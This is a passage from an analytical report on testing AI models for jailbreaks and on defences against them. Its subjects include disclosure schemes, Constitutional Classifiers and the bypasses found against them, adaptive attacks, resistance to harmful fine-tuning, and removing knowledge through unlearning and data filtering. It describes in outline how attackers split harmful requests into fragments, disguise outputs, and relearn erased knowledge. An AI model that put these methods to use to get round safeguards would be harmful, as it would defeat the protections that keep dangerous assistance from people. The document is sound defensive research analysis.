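Secrecy can also backfire. Some researchers refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements, and many jailbreakers post their findings on social media. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell one on the black market.

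Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose limiting confidentiality to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies without waiting. Developers would publish their grading criteria and keep their reporting programmes open all year, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals.

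In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks and grade every report against one standard, with specialists checking whether the answers are dangerous. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a deadline for fixing the problem. After that, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a developer-financed fund, and release statistics for each model.

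The template for jailbreak reporting is the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes among companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. Developers do not have to respond to these reports.

The comparison with software works well for hosted models, and in one respect jailbreaks are easier to handle. A software company has to wait for its customers to install a patch, while the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for every user at once, so the secrecy period could be short. The scheme would be much less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A clearing house would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive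 target for theft.

### Legal duties to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter describes how they should assess and manage serious risks. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based a sample safety framework mainly on that chapter, but warns that the sample may not fully comply.

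California's SB 53, another source for METR's sample, is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so it opens their testing to scrutiny more than it prescribes specific tests.

Federal oversight depends largely on arrangements between companies and the administration. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. These commitments are the company's own, and it has called for strong regulation that would apply the same rules to every leading developer. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

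## Strengthening refusals and filters with what the tests find

The sixth premise is that developers can use the findings of jailbreak tests to build safeguards that also stop attacks the testers didn't try. The best-documented fixes have made jailbreaks rarer and harder to find, in some cases without blocking more harmless requests. But skilled testers have usually found another jailbreak, sometimes within hours.

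### From a finding to a repair

The developer first has to reproduce the jailbreak, since a single harmful answer may have been luck. Staff then try it on other harmful requests to see how widely it works, and generate variants by rewording it, translating it or combining it with other techniques. The developer uses these variants to train either the model to refuse such requests or a safeguard classifier to block them.

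The training data also needs harmless requests that resemble the attack. If every encoded message in the data is harmful, a classifier may learn to block all encoded messages, including a student's homework on ciphers.

A classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate work. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a small error rate can block many of them. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 0.38% of the rest. It then blocks 95 harmful requests and about 3,800 harmless ones. With an error rate of 0.05%, it would wrongly block about 500.

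Retraining the model's own refusals involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes adding training examples near the boundary between requests the model should refuse and those it should answer. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless test requests, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But it safely handled 94.3% of the most severe requests, down from 95.8%.

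The last step is to test again. Repeating the original attack shows only whether the repair stops that attack, so a better test uses testers who know what has changed. During testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers see the classifiers' results and read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, which real attackers could not do.

### Training on attacks

Whether training on attacks generalises depends on what the examples have in common. If they all share some quirk of wording or format, the model can learn to recognise the quirk instead of the harmful meaning, and an attacker can get through by leaving out the quirk. Varying everything except the harmful meaning prevents this, because the model then has to learn to recognise the meaning itself.

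A defence called RPO adds text to the model's prompt, using a program to optimise that text against known attacks. The text seems to be too specific to those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack RPO succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests. The paper also reports no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompt defences like RPO and those that worked without them.

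RPO does not change the model's weights, so it is a weak test of what training can do. The same researchers also examined three defences that train the model on a mixture of attacks, in the hope that the variety will protect it against new ones. None of the 12 defences they studied was robust to a strong attacker who adapted to it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

To handle varied attacks, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules about content instead of a list of attacks. Anthropic hoped the classifiers would make it safe enough to release models that had crossed its own threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

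*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rules, or "constitution", list both what the system should block and what it should allow. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping to purify restricted ones. A helpful-only model writes requests and answers to match each rule. Further steps translate, paraphrase and disguise them, and a model generates new attacks from descriptions of known ones. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data.

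The 2025 system had two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned. One checked the user's request. The other checked the answer as the model generated it, estimated after every token whether the full answer would be harmful, and could stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and told them how it worked. About 183 were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One appeared to at first, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. A developer therefore has to test the whole system, including the code that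 connects its parts.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the attempts on systems with different safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and the request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers provided nearly all the protection against these attempts. The rate without safeguards was low, probably because many attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer very harmful.

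The prototype was unusable, however, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, with rules on chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. These attempts used techniques and disguises absent from the classifiers' training data, so the result is fairly good evidence that the training generalised. Classifiers trained on a wider range of disguises also generally did better. But the attacks were fixed, and the thousands of hours of human testing had been done on the prototype, not the improved version.

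The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set universal jailbreaks as the goal, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable help with every step of a long process. In their simplified model, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. This argument holds reasonably well for a novice, but Willison's objection is stronger for a group with some expertise, which might need only one or two of the answers.

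### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design in further testing. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. These attacks made the model less accurate, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

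To fix this, Anthropic had one classifier read the answer together with the request. This is more general than adding examples of the two attacks, because it gives the classifier information it previously lacked. The existing request classifier could read both without special training, but the new arrangement used 50% more compute than the old one.

To reduce computation, the researchers first screened traffic with a smaller classifier, which passed only about 10% of it to the larger one. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in the model's internal state by learned weights and adds up the results. The model already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

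Training such a probe is tricky because each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If training penalised the probe equally at every token, it would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the error at each token a different weight:

*weight of a token = exp(s/τ) ÷ sum of exp(s/τ) over all tokens*

Here s is the probe's harm score, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't block an answer. The constant τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has much more weight than an opening that the probe rates as harmless.

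In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. To get past both, an attacker has to find text that the classifier labels harmless and that also produces an internal state the probe labels harmless.

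Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. A bypass counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | High-risk bypasses | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
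| Request and answer read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The lower cost is the clearest improvement. The evidence for greater security is weaker because the tests found few bypasses. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four bypasses, with about a 12% chance of one or none. But the three newer versions together had eight bypasses in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Security therefore probably did improve, although the versions guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

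Anthropic compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But Anthropic's rebuilt copy of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the newer design accounts for little of that difference.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail. Bounty participants had not found such a jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

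Automated attacks remain a problem. AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking the month after Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and it later got past Anthropic's classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

### The classifier added to Fable 5

Before Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier as a narrower fix, aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but gives no figure for variants. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, adding to the false alarms from the model's enlarged safety margin.

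When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI similarly lets users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. After a false alarm, the user can then still get a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes it easier to justify a wide safety margin in what the classifier blocks.

A wide margin helps most against jailbreaks that make a harmful request look slightly safer, because the classifier still blocks the request. It does little against jailbreaks that make the request look entirely harmless.

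### The repairs to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours but could not verify whether the final fix worked.

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours and found a universal jailbreak. The company tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

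This before-and-after result is unusually clear because it measures completed work, not just compliance. But the 0% applies only to that one attack, and OpenAI does not report how well the new safeguards stopped variants of it.

Outside testers worked on the model at the same time. Four private organisations tested it for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI made changes between them. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to make the model less capable.

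By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This suggests that the repairs protected against the reported jailbreaks more than against jailbreaks in general. A criminal would probably need longer to find one, because AISI had far more access than an ordinary attacker, including the exact wording of the policy the monitor applied.

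OpenAI's measurements also suggest that its protection is weaker against cyber misuse than against biological misuse. On sets of deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cyber cases.

In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 with the same safeguards. OpenAI reports that the updated models resist jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors, but it measured this without the classifiers, and it describes no new outside test in its account of the safeguards. The jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra also cover only the model without classifiers. These results therefore can't show whether the repairs to the classifiers still work.

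### Adaptive attackers and the cost of an attack

AISI's repeated success fits with *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It argues that published defences often look strong because their developers test them against old attacks, or against automated ones that ignore how the defence works. The researchers instead designed attacks for each defence that repeatedly revised a prompt based on how well earlier versions had worked, and they also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

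The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing it would take to defeat it. They also tested each defence separately, whereas a commercial service combines several. Its developer mainly needs to make an attack too slow, expensive or conspicuous for most people who would attempt it.

OpenAI argues for its cyber safeguards on the grounds that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the effort would rise steeply if each exchange needed its own jailbreak. If exchanges were independent, an attacker who got past the safeguards 95% of the time would complete 100 in a row only about 0.6% of the time.

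The developer can also respond to the attacker. OpenAI reviews accounts that make repeated suspicious requests and may monitor them more closely, block more of their requests or ban them.

This reply is weak because it assumes that exchanges are independent. A universal jailbreak that works on one exchange is likely to work on the next, and AISI's worked throughout long tasks. Bans don't depend on that assumption, but attackers can open new accounts or go through a reseller. The increase in AISI's jailbreak times suggests that the safeguards have made attacks harder, but the published tests don't show that attacks are now too hard for a well-funded group.

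### Refusal that survives harmful fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. If that data is harmful, fine-tuning can get round the model's refusals, as prompts can. But the developer runs the training and can add to it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, use this control to preserve the model's refusals.

The researchers first fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 300 harmful examples. Without any defence, the models then complied with an average of 95.08% of harmful coding requests. Yet in the three models they checked, a simple probe of the internal state could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. As in earlier studies, the models had stopped refusing without losing the ability to recognise harm.

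Some refusals also failed partway through. For 32 requests, one fine-tuned model had at least a 90% chance of opening its answer with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases it went on to produce harmful content.

The researchers' method, SafeHold, therefore protects both the opening of a refusal and the rest of it. Before training starts, the developer chooses eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. Every training step then tries to reduce this total:

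*error on the customer's data + 0.6 × change in the opening + 1.0 × error on the full refusal*

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer have moved from the original model's. The third measures how poorly the model predicts the full standard refusal.

Models protected with SafeHold complied with an average of 23.05% of harmful requests, compared with 47.37% for the best of five other defences. When the researchers trained on only the first token of the refusal rather than the whole refusal, compliance rose to 61.68%. This supports Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training needs to reach beyond the first few tokens. The protected models refused only 2.73% of harmless requests, and on average they wrote working code slightly more often than the original models.

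The original models complied with 52.03% of the harmful requests before any harmful training, so SafeHold strengthened their refusals as well as preserving them. But even with SafeHold, the models still complied with nearly one request in four. The method is also sensitive to its settings, as halving or doubling the weight on the full refusal made all five models less safe. Tian and colleagues compared these settings on the same tests they used for their main results, so the method may do worse elsewhere.

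The SafeHold experiments did not include a customer who knows about the method and designs the training data to defeat it. The method also depends on the developer running the training, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without the two extra terms.

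## Removing harmful knowledge from the weights

Refusals, classifiers and SafeHold all leave harmful knowledge in the model, so they offer little protection once anyone can download the weights. To make an open-weight model safe in a dangerous subject, a developer therefore has to release it without knowledge of that subject. Developers can try to erase the knowledge after pretraining or prevent the model from learning it. Prevention has worked much better in published experiments, though mostly for facts and on small models.

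### A strict definition of removal

A developer has removed knowledge, in the strict sense, if recovering it from the model takes at least as much training as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. Suppose a model with no training on a subject needs 100 million tokens of text to reach a certain score. If the treated model reaches the same score with 5 million, most of the knowledge was probably still in its weights. The two models must otherwise be similar, because a model trained on a lot of ordinary biology will learn virology quickly even if its training data included no virology.

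Refusal clearly fails this test, because brief harmful fine-tuning can bring back answers even on subjects it never covered.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a more demanding definition. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after removal should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. In mathematical terms:

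*information shared by the treated weights and the correct answer = 0*

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers attack the model and check whether it outputs the harmful knowledge. The definition based on how much effort recovery takes is easier to test, but a finding that the knowledge has been removed covers only the attacks people have tried. Someone may later find an attack that takes less effort.

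### How unlearning works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which the makers of WMDP introduced in 2024, is the method that researchers most often use as a benchmark. It targets the model's internal state, not its answers. The developer collects texts on the hazardous subject and a second set of harmless texts, and picks a random point in the space of internal states. Training then adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

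*distance from the internal state on hazardous text to the random point + α × change in the internal state on harmless text*

When a prompt involves the hazardous subject, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the answer becomes incoherent. The constant α sets how strongly training protects the model's other abilities. A low α disrupts the model's handling of the hazardous subject more thoroughly but damages those other abilities.

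Another common method, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training on the hazardous text, making each correct next token less likely, while training the model normally on the harmless text.

Both methods can sharply lower a model's score on the unwanted subject, but Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks showed that the knowledge can remain despite a low score. Anyone who tests for remaining knowledge by retraining the model on that subject has to rule out that the retraining itself taught the model the answers.

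### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger ruled this out by testing the model on different facts from those they retrained it on. They used sets of 785 facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, chosen so that knowing some of them would hardly help anyone guess the rest. They applied unlearning to the whole set, retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Most of the experiments used the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The result was a recovery rate:

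*recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining*

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. The model could hardly have learned the other 157 facts from the 628, so most of the 157 must still have been in the weights.

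The recovery rate includes correct answers that were lucky guesses. If the original model got 60% of four-choice questions right, a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of about 42%. A rate of 88% would still mean that about 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing had returned.

Retraining recovered most of the dates even after Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

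Invented birthdays, which the researchers had recently taught the model by fine-tuning, were a partial exception. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate for these below 35%. Researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on facts from pretraining.

An attacker may need much less than 628 facts. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of what RMU suppressed. It also describes an attack that changes only the model's internal state as it runs and that raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

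### Newer unlearning methods

Some recent methods resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant patterns in a model's internal state, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Its method also changes minor patterns, and these changes largely survive retraining. On WMDP's computer-security questions, the treated model scored markedly lower after retraining than models treated with other methods.

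*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight model on hazardous biology, with higher scores meaning the model had forgotten more. After retraining on 60 examples, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.37 with an ordinary unlearning method, but was still 0.64 with the paper's added protection. This is an improvement, but retraining on 60 examples is a very small attack.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a more basic reason why erasing knowledge afterwards is hard. They trained a model to imitate the outputs of another that had never seen the unwanted information, which should be the ideal form of unlearning. A few steps of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, because the training had changed the model's outputs without removing the knowledge from its weights.

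Starting from fresh weights worked better. When Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialized model to imitate an unlearned one, it learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. They also developed a version that needs less compute, which starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. Many developers already train one model to imitate another, so they could add an unlearning step beforehand fairly easily.

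### Filtering the pretraining text

The strict definition of removal compares a model with one that has never read about the subject. Filtering the training data produces such a model to the extent that the filter catches everything, so it counts as removal almost automatically. Experiments are needed to measure how much the filter misses and how much work an attacker needs to teach the model the subject from scratch.

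In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. To build their filters, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the pretraining text for those terms with a simple program. The strong filter removed every document flagged by this search, about 8.4% of the total. A weaker filter used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage of pretraining and kept those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

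WMDP's biology questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

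The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as much text as pretraining and taking about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training text. They used a ready-made collection that its makers had designed to be fairly harmless. Assembling a truly dangerous equivalent would require expertise, which is a much greater obstacle for a novice than for a state laboratory.

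Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on a synthetic test, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A small fine-tuned classifier did nearly as well, so they used that. Adding Sonnet as a second check on the flagged documents made the filtered model slightly better at harmful questions than an unfiltered one, so success on synthetic documents evidently didn't carry over to real ones.

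With the small classifier alone, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction in the model's advantage over guessing, which was only 8.7 percentage points to begin with. Other abilities did not drop significantly. The researchers give the model's size only as "medium" and did not test how easily fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

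### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude, because a model could still learn hazardous facts from stray sentences in the documents that remain. Early language models picked up some French this way, from scattered phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the model either was not trained on them or saw a placeholder instead.

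Replacing the tokens made the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both effects grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. It was also about ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

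Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model worse at medicine while it learned everything else. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of reversed training on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker would need to train the model on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered one. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion weights. Its last two columns give the increase in error over an unfiltered model before the attack.

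| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Error on medical questions | Error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with reversed training | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 |

Before the attack, RMU looked like the strongest method on medical questions, but it added little to the amount of training needed to relearn the material. Models given reversed training needed about 20 times as much to relearn it as models given document filtering alone, even though the filtered models had never seen most of it. For the smallest models, the multiple was only about 3.

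Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the pretraining text, and far less than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The two attacks had different goals, which probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi count an attack as successful once the model predicts medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does, and a model can get part of the way there by learning how such articles are written. When they continued the attack well beyond that point, the model with reversed training still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone.

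### Confining knowledge to weights that developers can delete

Filters need accurate labels, and accurate labels are expensive at the scale of a pretraining corpus. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model read everything but steered the unwanted knowledge into a small reserved set of weights. They tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. The method handles three kinds of text differently:

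- Text labelled as biology can change only the reserved weights.
- The model processes some text labelled as something else with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to manage without them.
- All the remaining text trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates labelling errors because unlabelled biology text also tends to change the reserved weights once they have begun to specialise. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. The labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but after deletion the model performed on Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the remaining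 weights as models got larger, although the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

On Wikipedia, restoring the lost biology after confinement took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The attacker therefore had to supply about two thirds as much biology text as the original training text contained (about 137 million tokens). This result comes closer to the strict definition than any unlearning result above. Part of the resistance may reflect a slightly weaker model, since confinement weakened it about as much as wasting 5% of the computing power would.

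Confining harmful knowledge to removable weights also gives the developer two models from one training run. A hosted service could offer the complete version to vetted biologists and the reduced one to everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own removable module, and reports that one such model approximates five models trained on separately filtered text. If the developer releases the weights publicly, however, it has to delete the modules first, because anyone who downloads the model could turn a disabled module back on.

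### Knowledge from outside the weights

A model can use facts it has never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on hazardous biology and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal state on hazardous text, stopped models from using the passages, and it worked alongside filtering. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

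*UnUnlearning* (2024) concludes that even perfect removal cannot replace filters on a model's inputs and outputs. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could read the same pages without the model, so the uplift may be small. This argument is reasonable for simple facts, but less convincing when the user struggles to understand a paper or adapt its method, because a model with good general knowledge of biology could still help with that.

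Another difficulty is that a model might infer harmful knowledge from harmless facts, which no filter would remove. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained on scattered clues about an unnamed city could state that it was Paris, although no training document said so. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models were weak at this kind of inference. Both studies are old for this field and concern conclusions that a model reaches without writing out its reasoning. Current models can work through a problem step by step, so they have less need to make the connection during training.

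### Skills and legitimate research

Filtering is least promising for skills such as finding software flaws. A developer could remove articles about hacking, but a model would still learn a lot about flaws from ordinary code and from reinforcement learning on repairing programs. Removing the code as well would ruin the model for programmers, including those who defend systems. None of the filtering experiments above attempted this. Deeb and Roger's test also fails for skills, because practice on some programming problems improves performance on the rest, so a tester couldn't tell whether the model had recovered an old skill or learned a new one.

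Even for facts, removal also deletes useful knowledge. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, every method also increased the error on biology questions. The loss would most affect researchers who work on vaccines or outbreaks, because their reading overlaps most with an attacker's.

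Unlearning can also damage models in stranger ways. In an example from *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), a model treated with RMU was given the facts about an author's upbringing in the prompt and replied with strings of nonsense syllables. The survey on cyber defence describes a related fault, in which a word from the erased subject makes the model answer an otherwise harmless question badly.

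### When harmful text makes a model easier to control

Some evidence suggests that developers should leave some toxic text in the training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about 1 billion weights on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an abusive forum. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it could detect toxic text, and the more clearly its internal state differed between toxic and harmless text. This clearer difference made toxicity easier to suppress afterwards.

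Without any intervention, the model trained with 10% toxic data from 4chan was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then pushed both models' internal states away from toxicity. With a weak push, the 4chan model scored 16.3. The clean model scored 19.8 even with a strong push, which also did more damage to its general ability. The benefit of adding toxic data began to shrink beyond 10%.

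Li and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on 200 harmful requests. With a strong push, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of requests for the model trained with toxic data and 46% for the model trained without it. The difference is 15 requests, which could easily be chance.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with their own findings. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can act on without precise facts, so filtering toxic text removes little ability and may leave the model worse at recognising what it should avoid. A laboratory method depends on specific facts from a small number of documents, and a model that lacks those facts can't supply the method. This distinction is plausible but still a hypothesis, though Rathi and Radford's results support it, since their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. A developer could therefore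 filter out virology methods and keep abusive forum posts.

### What prompts can and cannot establish

Jailbreak tests are an easy way to disprove a claim that knowledge was removed, because a model that scores well above chance using only its own weights still has the knowledge. Developers can also use the tests to learn which subjects to filter next time, and whether a filtered model becomes dangerous once it has a search tool.

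Jailbreak tests can't prove that knowledge is gone, because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that models treated with RMU resisted many automated attacks, but hand-written attacks then succeeded. Lee and colleagues' imitation experiment is even stronger evidence, because the model had learned to answer like one that lacked the knowledge, yet the information was easy to bring back.

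Certifying removal would take a serious attempt to retrain the model, using many settings. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths on one method designed to make fine-tuning harder, and got accuracy as high as from fine-tuning the original model. The strict definition also requires a comparison model pretrained without the subject. For a model like Beam, that would mean repeating a pretraining run of 23.8 trillion tokens. The largest models of stated size pretrained from scratch for the experiments above are those in *Deep Ignorance*, which have about a seventieth as many weights as Beam.
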